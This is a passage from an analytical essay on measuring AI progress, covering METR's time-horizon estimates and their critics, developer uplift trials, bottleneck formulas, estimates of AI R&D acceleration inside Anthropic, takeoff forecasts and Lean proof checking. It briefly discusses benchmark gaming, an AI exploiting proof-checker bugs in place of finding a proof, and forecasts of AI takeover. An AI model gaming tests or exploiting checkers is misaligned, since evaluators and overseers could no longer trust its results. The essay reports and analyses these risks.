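Opus 4.6 was close to that ceiling, so its estimated horizon depended heavily on the method. The table gives several estimates, mostly from METR's checks. The last comes from *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which applies the same idea to another benchmark and uses a language model to predict how long people would take.

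| Calculation | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 12 hours (95% interval: 5.3 to 66) |
| Treating tasks longer than 8 hours as 8-hour tasks | About 10 to 11 hours |
| Counting every task under 15 minutes as a pass | 9 hours |
| Leaving out tasks that METR has made public | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Using the WeirdML tasks | 38 hours |

Counting the model's few careless failures on very short tasks as passes lowers its 50% horizon by a quarter, to 9 hours, even though it gives the model credit it didn't earn. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there flatten the curve and raise its predictions for long tasks. Without those failures the curve is steeper, which lowers the 50% horizon but nearly doubles the 80% horizon, to just over two hours.

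The human times are noisy too. METR calculates that 80% of its researchers' estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. The longest estimates are probably too high, because a task is more likely to rank among the longest if someone overestimated it. METR's correction for this noise, which is very uncertain, would cut the best systems' 50% horizons by about 30%.

The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while a systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If METR's engineers were all twice as slow as they should be, every horizon would double and the growth rate would stay the same. But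 ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out a bias that grows with difficulty. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its best engineers, the times for those tasks would be too short compared with the rest, and the true growth would be faster than the chart shows.

It is also unclear how much improvement each doubling represents. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reports that the step from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute ones is much easier for AI systems than the step from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The straight line on METR's chart describes how systems have improved on these tasks so far, and the next tenfold step need not be as hard as the last.

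### METR's critics and its replies

Many people object that a 50% success rate is far too low for real use. One version of this argument, on the page of Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, says that 50% is excellent if a person checks each result and throws away the failures, but that code that goes straight to a customer needs somewhere between 95% and 99.9%. METR replies that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could ruin the result. That is right, because if errors made 2% of the tasks impossible, no system could score 99%. METR also expects the trend at high reliability to look like the trends at 50% and 80%, which are very similar.

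Even if the 80% and 99% horizons grow at a similar rate to the 50% horizon, they reach any given task length much later. With the illustrative slope of 0.6, the 80% horizon is a tenth as long as the 50% horizon, a delay of about a year at the current pace. The 99% horizon would trail by more than three years.

Another complaint is that AI companies can train their models for the test. *How to game the METR plot* points out that HCAST, which supplies most of METR's tasks, has public task descriptions, and that only 14 tasks fell in one crucial range of a few hours. Many of those were security puzzles and machine-learning exercises, which companies openly try to improve at. METR has published only about 15% of its tasks in full, and excluding them usually changes a model's 50% horizon by 5–10%. Opus 4.6 was the exception, with a 40% drop. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public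 tasks, and METR suspects that the model is simply good at optimisation problems. These checks are decent evidence against leaked answers, but they can't detect practice on similar puzzles, which would raise a model's horizon without improving its other programming as much.

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that METR's tasks are unrealistic, and notes that no model had scored above 30% on the messiest half of them. METR largely concedes this. Its tasks are self-contained and have clear instructions, and the agents in its original study did worse on messier ones. METR also says that a two-hour task is one a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, and that someone who already knew the project might be much quicker. This is a serious limitation for predictions about whole jobs, but it matters less for the rapid scenario, which compares AI with freelancers, who are often new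 to a client's code.

The length of a very long task is hard to interpret. A commenter on *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR* suggests that a 16-hour task is basically two 8-hour tasks joined together. METR tries to exclude work that splits this easily, and considers a thousand one-hour maths problems to be a one-hour task done a thousand times. But companies give month-long projects to teams. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra passes on a colleague's proposal to measure such projects by the calendar time a large team would need. For METR's tasks so far, a team would need nearly as long as one person. The two times would differ more on larger projects, where dozens of AI agents working in parallel might finish a "one-year" job made up mostly of independent pieces.

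### Contests, patches and real requests

Contests offer the most direct comparison with the best programmers. At the September 2025 world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, OpenAI's models solved all 12 problems, while the best university team solved 11. Two months earlier, OpenAI had entered a ten-hour optimisation contest run by the Japanese company AtCoder. Its system beat every finalist except the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak. AI has improved a great deal since then, but the result shows how a single person can make the claim "no human can outperform AI" false. Contest problems are also fully specified and come with a scoring rule, and nobody has to maintain the winning program afterwards.

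Benchmarks such as SWE-bench are closer to ordinary work. They give an AI a real problem from an open-source project, then run tests on its patch (proposed code change). Project maintainers rejected half of the AI patches that had passed the tests, citing poor quality and broken conventions, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). If the same proportion applied to a system whose patches passed the tests on 80% of problems, maintainers would accept its work on 40%. But maintainers also send back human patches, which people then revise. A fair comparison would let the AI revise its work too, and would report how often the same maintainers reject human patches.

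The widest gap between benchmark results and performance at work appears in companies' own records. OpenAI reported in November that its models perform worse on tasks that employees assign them than on METR's original tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses data from OpenAI and Google to estimate the size of the difference. By Naam's extrapolation, the best systems had a METR-style 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on 1 September, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure of roughly 12 minutes and 177 times Google's figure of roughly 9 minutes.

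Naam converted his figure of 26.7 hours from a general index of AI capability; METR did not measure it. The ratios shrink to 33 and 41 when he compares the same models instead of the overall frontier. The choice of 80% also matters, because if more than a fifth of employees' requests were impossible or too vague for anyone to fulfil, even a perfect programmer would have no 80% horizon. Naam addresses this objection in his article, but the best way to settle it would be to measure how often skilled employees complete the same requests. Even with a generous allowance for bad requests, a factor of 33 is hard to reconcile with the idea that a benchmark horizon carries over directly to daily work.

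### More code, but how much more software?

Researchers also measure uplift, the extra output people produce with AI. In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, who did 246 tasks in projects they knew well. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, yet believed it had made them 20% faster. The finding applies only to those developers and that generation of tools, but it is still a reason to be cautious about surveys that ask programmers how much time AI saves them.

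METR reported in a post and its *February 2026 progress report* that it had trouble repeating the experiment with newer tools, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI and some held back tasks they might have had to do unaided. Developers from the original trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took an estimated 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). The true saving was probably larger, since the missing tasks were probably the ones where AI helped most.

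Even if AI greatly reduces the time spent coding, it may not lead to much more finished software. Suppose writing code is a third of the work behind a release, and AI makes it three times as fast while design, review and testing take as long as before. The whole release would then be finished only about 1.3 times as fast.

### Would a company rather lose its engineers or its AI?

The AI Futures Project defines an "Automated Coder" as an AI that would be worth more to the leading AI company than all its human software engineers. An AI could meet this standard and still be worse than the best engineers at the hardest problems, as long as it did everything else cheaply and in huge quantities. The definition therefore describes an AI's value to one company, while the scenario's phrase compares the quality of its work with that of human programmers.

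Outsiders could check parts of this standard if companies published the right records. When a coding AI goes offline for a day, a company can see how much work its engineers finish without it. Holidays roughly show the opposite case, when agents are running and most engineers are away. Short outages and holidays would mislead, because engineers can postpone the work that needs AI, and agents can spend a week following instructions that engineers wrote before leaving. A better test would compare two teams on similar projects for several months, one with engineers and no AI, the other with AI directed only by researchers.

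Some developers in METR's follow-up wouldn't work without AI, which is evidence that losing the tools would now set developers back, but it doesn't show how much the tools could do without developers. Spending is also a poor guide to dependence, since a company may pay little for something it could not do without.

### A contest that someone could run

Testers can still measure only by proxy whether AI outperforms every freelance programmer, but they could get much closer than they have. They could draw a random sample of paid software jobs, hire several freelancers for each, and give an AI the same brief and budget. Everyone could answer the client's questions and revise their work, and the client would then choose the best result without knowing who produced it. The Remote Labor Index already uses real freelance projects from many fields, though it compares AI with only one professional's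 work on each. Testers could also measure the cost condition, since METR has begun to calculate when agents become more expensive than people. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* calls this measure the expenditure horizon.

Such a contest would directly measure how often AI beats the participating freelancers on jobs like those in the sample. METR's November results make it likely that AI would beat most of them on well-specified jobs that take a day or less. The maintainers' rejections and the companies' internal figures are reasons to expect a much closer result on long or vague jobs. Concluding that AI can outperform every human programmer would still require an argument about the specialists who didn't take part.

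## Can AI's speed-up of research be measured?

In the rapid scenario, autonomous AI researchers finish years of work in months, weeks or days. *AI 2027* goes further and describes AI research speeding up until a year of progress takes a few hours. An AI that programs better than every rival is not enough for either scenario, because an AI can be extremely fast at one task and barely change how soon a discovery is made.

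Suppose an AI takes ten minutes to write an analysis program that would have taken a scientist five hours. That task went 30 times faster, but the project may finish only a week or two early, because it also includes choosing what to test, waiting for the experiment and working out why it failed. The pace of the whole field also depends on factors such as which projects people choose and how much each finished project adds. If every laboratory finishes in half the time but three of them now publish the same result, the field's pace hasn't doubled.

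Researchers can measure the time AI saves on a task by timing people against a control group, as METR did in its trials with developers. The time to finish a project is easy to record but hard to compare, because people rarely do the same project twice. To measure the pace of a field, which the progress multiplier describes, researchers need some measure of progress itself. Usage figures can't replace any of these measurements. Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) analysed 207,000 research sessions to learn how scientists use the company's model Claude, but a task can take up thousands of sessions even if it never delayed a discovery.

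### How slow steps limit a project

Let *s* be the share of a project's original time that AI speeds up, and *k* the number of times faster that share becomes. The rest continues at human pace, so

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-s)+s/k}$$

The parts of a project that AI doesn't speed up limit how much faster the whole project can go. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. If AI does 90% of a project ten times faster, the whole project goes 5.3 times faster. If AI does that 90% instantly, the project still goes only ten times faster, because the other tenth takes as long as before.

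Cutting three years of work to 30 days is a 36.5-fold speed-up. Even if AI did its share instantly, no more than 30 days of the original work, about 2.7%, could stay at human pace. The limit is lower if the AI's share takes any time.

| Speed of AI on its share | Most that can stay at human pace |
|---|---|
| 50 times human pace | 8 days (0.8%) |
| 100 times | 19 days (1.8%) |
| 1,000 times | 29 days (2.6%) |
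| Instant | 30 days (2.7%) |

One slow step can limit how much AI speeds up a whole project. If a crop scientist has to wait four months for a growing season, AI can't speed up a three-year project more than ninefold, even if it does everything else instantly.

The formula assumes a fixed list of steps, done one after another. Researchers can sometimes run steps at the same time, or skip an experiment because they can predict its result. A different route to the same answer may allow a much larger maximum speed-up, so the formula is most reliable for steps that nobody knows how to avoid.

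### The bet in *AI 2027*

The later milestones in *AI 2027* require almost all research work to go faster than human pace. By the formula, a progress multiplier of 250 allows at most 0.4% of the original research time, or about a day and a half per year, to stay at human pace. A multiplier of 2,000 allows about four hours. Critics object that AI research depends on experiments, which take computing and time, and that faster thinking doesn't shorten a training run.

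Kokotajlo and his co-authors accept that experiments are a bottleneck and include this in their story. By September 2027, their fictional company runs 300,000 copies of a superhuman researcher, each thinking about 50 times faster than a person. Together the copies do as much thinking as 15 million people, but they speed up algorithmic progress only about 50 times because the company lacks the computing power to test all their ideas.

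Forecasts of the larger multipliers rely on AI's research taste improving. If an AI learns from one experiment what a human team would learn from ten, the same computers produce ten times as many findings. These forecasts assume that better judgement will keep shrinking the part of research that has to wait for experiments.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, and in some cases beat human experts. This is some evidence that AI predictions could replace experiments. But a 250-fold multiplier requires something close to making nearly all experiments unnecessary, which is much harder than picking the better of two ideas.

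### Two famous proofs, checked in days

AI has already shortened some very long projects. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) reports that dozens of AI agents under one researcher wrote the proof in 11 days. In October, the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The human proof is about 15,000 pages long. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that dozens of agents directed by its staff finished the computer-checked version in 24 days.

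In both projects, the agents formalised mathematics that people had already worked out, rewriting it in a language precise enough for a program to check every step. Andrew Wiles spent about seven years on Fermat's Last Theorem before he and Richard Taylor completed the proof, which appeared in 1995. Around a hundred mathematicians built the classification over several decades. Formalisers can also draw on public libraries of checked mathematics, which volunteers have been extending for years.

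The agents' times are known exactly, but the speed-ups depend on what their work is compared with. For Fermat, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had begun a human-led formalisation in 2024 with five years of funding, and planned only to reduce the theorem to results that mathematicians knew by the 1980s. Five years is 166 times as long as the 11 days the agents took. For the classification, the best comparison is Georges Gonthier's team, which took six years to formalise one important part of it, the odd-order theorem. The original proof of that theorem filled 255 pages, and at the same rate per page, 15,000 pages would take about 350 years, over 5,000 times as long as the agents needed. A sensibly organised project would take less time, because a larger team could share the pages and later chapters could reuse earlier ones.

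Formalising a known proof suits AI almost perfectly. The goal is fixed, a route to it exists, and the work splits into many pieces. A program quickly checks whether each step is valid, and nobody has to wait for cells to grow or a model to train. In the formula, *s* is close to 1. The agents did have to repair parts of the argument, because formalising the classification exposed errors, mostly minor, in the published proofs.

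In open research, people don't know in advance whether any method will work or whether the result will be worth having. Proving new theorems, which AI now also does, is closer to open research than formalisation is. According to Newsroom America, reinforcement learning has driven AI's gains in mathematics and coding, where a program can check the answer, but is harder to apply to tasks like choosing a research direction, where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. The two formalisations are strong evidence that AI can do years of checkable work in weeks. They are much weaker evidence that it can speed up the development of tailor-made cancer cures as much as the scenario describes.

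### What could be measured inside an AI company?

AI research falls somewhere between a proof and a drug trial. Much of it is programming, and results often come back within hours or days, but large experiments need scarce computers and someone has to choose which to run. Chan and colleagues divide the work into finding and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. They point out that existing benchmarks mainly cover software engineering, and propose that companies and outsiders track a wider set of measures, several of which relate to speed.

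| Measure | What it could reveal | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Tests on AI research tasks | Which work AI could take over | Test tasks are tidier than daily work |
| Randomised trials with and without AI | Time that AI really saves | Trials are slow, and the tools may be out of date by the end |
| Staff surveys | How much faster people feel they work, team by team | People misjudge their own speed |
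| Researchers' use of time | Which steps still need people | More time spent checking could mean worse AI or more careful people |
| Number of researchers | Whether AI replaces staff | A company may hire more people because AI makes each one more valuable |
| Division of computing | How much goes to experiments and how much to AI workers | Outsiders can only estimate it |
| Share of spending on machines instead of people | Whether the company relies more on machines | Chip prices and salaries also change it |

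Chan and colleagues stress that no single measure tracks automation perfectly, so they want companies to combine several. They also propose measures of oversight, such as how often AI makes high-stakes decisions and how many of its errors escape human review. These oversight measures also matter for judging speed, because a company can always go faster for a while by checking less.

AI has improved quickly on benchmarks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes one that tests whether AI can reproduce research results, on which success rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. But high scores on tasks like these may be weak evidence about acceleration. In a 2025 pilot survey by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute, both experts and superforecasters thought that an AI beating people on RE-Bench, a set of day-long research-engineering tasks, would be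 little guide to whether progress would accelerate. Many of them already expected AI to outperform people on it by 2027.

AI companies have also published their own figures. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Claude writes more than 80% of the code Anthropic adds to its products and systems, and that Anthropic's engineers ship about eight times as much code per quarter as they did before 2025.

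Suppose Anthropic's researchers used to spend half their time coding. If research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, the bottleneck formula would apply, so even instant coding could only double their output, and they could use only twice as much code. Eight times as much code therefore means that the extra code partly replaces other work, that much of it adds little, or both. Economists often describe partial replacement with a Cobb–Douglas function, which raises each input to a power and multiplies the results. With equal weight on code and everything else, eight times the code gives √8, or about 2.8, times as much research. But if AI uses twice as many lines for the same job, and half of what remains after adjusting for that is barely useful, then useful code has only doubled and research output has risen 1.4-fold.

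Employees' own estimates tend to be higher. In a May review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, because of its small sample, its coarse questions, its framing, and the general difficulty of getting calibrated answers about productivity. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research asked Anthropic to disclose what employees had been asked and how long they had spent answering. A fourfold productivity gain would be reason to expect advanced AI much sooner, so it matters whether employees timed themselves or guessed.

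In September, Anthropic began publishing more systematic data in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates computing. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports the headline figure. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go only 1.35 times faster. The actual speed-up could be higher, because AI also helps with work that people lead, or lower, because leading a task doesn't make it instant.

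### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence so far comes from outsiders who saw a company's internal records. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from August to October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied data on computing, staffing and the scores of unreleased models. Anthropic didn't pay METR but let it use Anthropic's models for free.

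METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR concluded that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, and wrote that it wouldn't be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but didn't mention the restriction to well-specified tasks, on which AI has generally improved the most.

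The measured acceleration depends on how one analyses the data. Other reasonable analyses gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer gave 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR for this lower figure. The index may have understated how capable Anthropic's earlier models were, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

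Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the data from public models alone could be explained by a single jump when Claude Mythos appeared, with progress otherwise unchanged. Data from unreleased models make that explanation much harder to defend, so outsiders can't check the most important part of the trend without the company's help.

Even if the pace of progress has doubled, AI need not be the reason. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. METR guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and that other factors played a larger part in late 2025. This is hard to judge because an acceleration of similar size has happened before without anyone crediting it mainly to automated research.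 Epoch AI found that progress on its index sped up by 90% in April 2024, around the time reasoning models emerged and companies began to invest more in reinforcement learning.

METR may have better grounds for its 80% figure than the public can see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, so readers have to trust METR's judgement on the point that matters most for takeoff. Much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine it.

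For now, AI contributes mostly by helping human researchers. According to Globaia's summary of the assessment, AI can't yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training, although researchers describe "signs of life".

A company's wording can also hide how close it is to a threshold. Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling in the rate of progress as a warning level if AI automation is a plausible cause. Its public risk report in August said that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. The private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed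 that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the warning level. An estimate with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 cannot show whether a company is just under or just over a limit of 2.

### How much faster must the researchers be?

Doubling the pace of AI progress would require researchers to work much more than twice as fast, as Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*.

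Capability grows through better software and through more computing for training. Forecasters combine the two as effective compute, the amount of computing that would have matched a new model's performance with the old methods. If a company uses twice the computing and its software needs half as much for the same result, effective compute has risen fourfold. Suppose software used to supply a share *f* of the growth, measured in doublings, and the growth of computing hasn't changed. For total growth to double, software progress must speed up by a factor *m*, where

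$$(1-f)+fm=2, \qquad m = 1+\frac{1}{f}$$

If half the growth came from software, *m* is 3, and if two-thirds did, *m* is 2.5. Cotra also gives a range of 2.5 to 3, then widens it to 2 to 3 because METR's estimate is uncertain and AI may not have caused all of the speed-up.

Software progress needs both researchers and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, in a Cobb–Douglas function, so the speed-up in labour must be the square of the speed-up in software. Making software progress 2 to 3 times faster therefore requires labour to be 4 to 9 times faster. Faster researchers also use up the easy ideas sooner, so after several months they need even more help to keep up the pace. Cotra therefore estimates that labour must speed up about 10-fold, close to the roughly 12-fold gain that Anthropic employees informally report. She compares this to each researcher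 living through ten days while one passes outside, which a company couldn't reproduce by hiring ten times as many people.

The agreement with the employees is weaker evidence than it looks, because the equal weights are an assumption. If labour had a weight of 0.3 instead of 0.5, speeding up software 2.5-fold would take about 21 times the labour. If experiments were a strict bottleneck, no amount of labour would produce that speed-up. The same measured doubling could therefore mean that researchers work five times faster, or twenty times faster, or that something other than AI labour caused it.

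In August, before METR's assessment, Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project estimated when AI would become an Automated Coder. Their preferred method starts with coding uplift. An uplift of 1 means no gain, so they assumed that the excess over 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the doubling time of the excess at five months, and the uplift for an Automated Coder at 20. The excess then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months.

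Kokotajlo's inputs were judgements. He put current uplift at 2, between the 1.04 to 1.2 implied by METR's developer trials, which probably understated the gain, and the average of 4 in a survey of Anthropic staff. His growth rate relied on the same series of surveys, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Those reports would overstate the growth rate if respondents' exaggeration grew with excitement about new models, though not if they exaggerated by a constant factor.

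The group also used revenue, which is easier to audit. The leading AI company's annual revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch index. The forecasters could guess how much revenue an Automated Coder would bring in, then use that to estimate how capable it would be and when it would arrive. But revenue doesn't measure how much research has sped up, because a company can increase its revenue by lowering its margins, winning customers from a rival, or giving customers computing that it used to spend on training.

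Lifland and colleagues drew a more direct figure from METR's assessment. They calculated that AI alone now makes progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Progress at 1.9 times the old rate is a gain of 0.9, and AI's 80% share of that is about 0.7. By their reckoning, AI's contribution is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. But using the estimate of 1.4 from all developers' models and crediting AI with half the gain gives 1.2. Mowshowitz notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 this year, a range that includes this lower figure.

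### When does a speed-up feed itself?

Suppose AI does the research, and each doubling in the efficiency of its software lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers. Ideas get harder to find, so each doubling takes *g* times as much research as the one before, and therefore *g*/2 times as long. If *g* is 1.5, each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the last. After a first doubling of six months, all later ones would fit within another 18 months, and progress would stop only at a physical limit. If *g* is 3, each doubling takes 1.5 times as long as the last, so progress slows.

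The need for experiments makes the condition for a takeoff stricter. If labour and experiment computing matter equally and computing stays fixed, doubling the number of AI researchers speeds up research by a factor of only √2, or about 1.41. The next doubling takes *g*/1.41 times as long, so with *g* at 1.5, each doubling takes about 6% longer than the last and progress gradually slows. Without the need for experiments, the same difficulty of finding ideas would lead to a takeoff. More chips or better-chosen experiments could make a takeoff possible again.

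A measured speed-up of 1.7 doesn't show which case applies, because it describes the current pace and not how that pace will respond to the next improvement. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That finding is relevant, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks.

METR had asked experts and superforecasters a similar question in its 2025 pilot. They estimated the chance that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. At that rate, progress that used to take a year would take four months. The median expert put the chance at 20% and the median superforecaster at 8%. Both groups thought faster growth in physical computing was unlikely, and that improvements made after a model's initial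 training were the most likely source of acceleration.

The two groups' forecasts moved closer when METR asked them to assume that AI could beat human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' hardly moved, at 20.5%. METR concluded that testing for this ability would resolve most of the disagreement, though with only 18 people, one or two answers could shift a median. The groups still disagreed widely about the consequences. Superforecasters put the chance of each of four extreme outcomes, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, below 0.5%, while the experts' median was above 18% for each. The gap remained when they were asked to assume a threefold acceleration.

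The measured speed-up depends heavily on the baseline. METR's estimate of 1.9 for Anthropic compares recent progress with a period that began just as the 2024 acceleration did. Multiplying it by Epoch AI's 1.9 for that earlier acceleration gives about 3.6. This product is very rough because the two figures come from different indexes, one for a single company and one for the whole industry. Still, a pace of progress that has doubled since 2025 may have more than tripled since 2023, so the pilot's threshold could be closer than it seems. To meet it, Anthropic would also have to keep up a threefold pace for two years.

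Lifland and colleagues used several methods in November to forecast when AI researchers would become superhuman, which they define roughly as when a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones.

| Method | Forecast date |
|---|---|
| Continue the recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Continue the growth in the labour speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
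| Continue the trend in how much of Anthropic's research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Continue the rise in speed-up per point of capability | July or December 2027 |
| Apply Tom Davidson's simple feedback model, assuming that better software alone can sustain a takeoff | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the group's full model that match a speed-up of 1.7 | February 2027 (median) |

The agreement is weaker support than six independent forecasts would be, because nearly all the evidence comes from one company and several of the methods use the same surveys or the same estimate of 1.7. In August, even the most aggressive version of the model used in the last method gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November. By keeping only the runs that match, the method relies on the model's most extreme outcomes just after its typical ones proved wrong.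 The group lists possible reasons for the failure but reached no firm conclusion.

The forecasters have revised their dates quickly before. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. Seven months later, he and his colleagues expected the harder milestone in 2027.

Other people read the same evidence differently. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months. The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel gave much slower forecasts in April and May 2026. Assuming that AGI arrives this century, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The panel answered before METR's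 assessment, and its definition of AGI covers every mainly non-physical occupation, so part of the gap comes from forecasting different things. Even so, at least one of these groups must be badly wrong about feedback, because a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 followed by AGI in 2050 would mean that automated research had stalled for two decades or that other occupations had proved extraordinarily hard to automate.

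### Tests that would narrow the range

An AI company could learn more about how much AI speeds up its research by running an experiment than by interviewing its staff. It could randomly assign some research teams to use last year's models for three months, then compare how much each team's discoveries improved the next system. Because teams share code and ideas, those using the older models would still benefit from the new ones, so the result would probably understate the speed-up. The experiment would also slow the company's research, so probably no company will volunteer to run it.

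For other sciences, testers could choose projects that took people several years and finished after the AI's training data ends. How long people took is on record, and the AI couldn't have memorised the answer. Testers would give the AI the original question, the earlier literature and the same access to laboratories, and time it. They would have to choose projects regardless of whether they succeeded, because an AI given only successful projects could infer that an answer exists.

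The speed-up on a single task and the time AI takes to formalise a known proof are directly measurable. A speed-up of research from years to days is *measurable by proxy*, because even a good sample of past projects doesn't show how long people would have needed for the next one. The progress multiplier inside an AI company is also *measurable by proxy*, and current estimates are uncertain by at least a factor of two. Whether the speed-up leads to further speed-ups is *observable only after the fact*, since it depends on how research responds to AI systems that don't exist yet.

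## Can AI's mathematical discoveries be scored?

Mathematics is the easiest science in which to test AI for discoveries, because a computer can check whether a proof is correct. On 20 November 2026, mathematicians learned of two proposed proofs of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in their field. Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote one without AI, in a draft of about 900 pages. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reported four days later that mathematicians were still working through it. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, produced the other with Claude in 17 million lines of computer code, and other mathematicians confirmed within about a day that it was correct.

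### What a proof checker can settle

Alpöge and Claude wrote their proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A Lean file states a theorem and then gives an argument that the computer can break down into basic logical steps. A small program called the kernel checks each step and rejects the proof if any doesn't follow. It applies the same rules to every proof, so a tester doesn't have to trust the AI or understand its argument.

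The kernel can't check whether the theorem in the file is the one people care about. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Kevin Buzzard's blog, gives a Lean statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for natural numbers when *n* is at least 3. But Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Nobody could prove that version, so someone would soon notice the mistake. A mistake that makes a theorem easier than intended is more dangerous, because the kernel would accept a proof of it.

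Some statements are much harder to vet than others. The Riemann hypothesis takes one line of Lean and rests on definitions in Mathlib, a library that experts check by hand. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the project that produced the statement, well before any AI had a proof. The classification of finite simple groups, which AI agents formalised in October, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, many of them outside Mathlib. According to Xena, the best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof works. The theorem is that every finite simple group is on a certain list. If a faulty definition had left a group off, the theorem would be false and no proof would exist. This argument is weaker against a faulty definition that adds something that doesn't belong on the list.

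The checker might have a bug that an AI could exploit instead of finding a proof. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls a spike in bugs found in Lean's kernel and other checkers in 2026, as AI models became good at finding them. He has not seen an AI exploit one unless someone asked it to. The usual protection is to run several checkers written by different programmers, since a false proof would have to fool them all. Breitner also wrote a checker with a proof that it can't accept a false theorem, as long as standard set theory is sound.

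Even a perfect check of a proof doesn't show whether the result is new, who deserves the credit or whether it matters. In October 2025, OpenAI staff announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but the model had only found solutions that were already published. Credit can be harder to establish, because companies hold the records of how a proof came about. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem of whether the equations for fluid motion can break down. Rumours about the proof's origins were already circulating among mathematicians, and OpenAI denied all the allegations, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) observes that mathematicians now use Lean as a time-stamp to claim a theorem before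 they have written an explanation of it.

### From known answers to open problems

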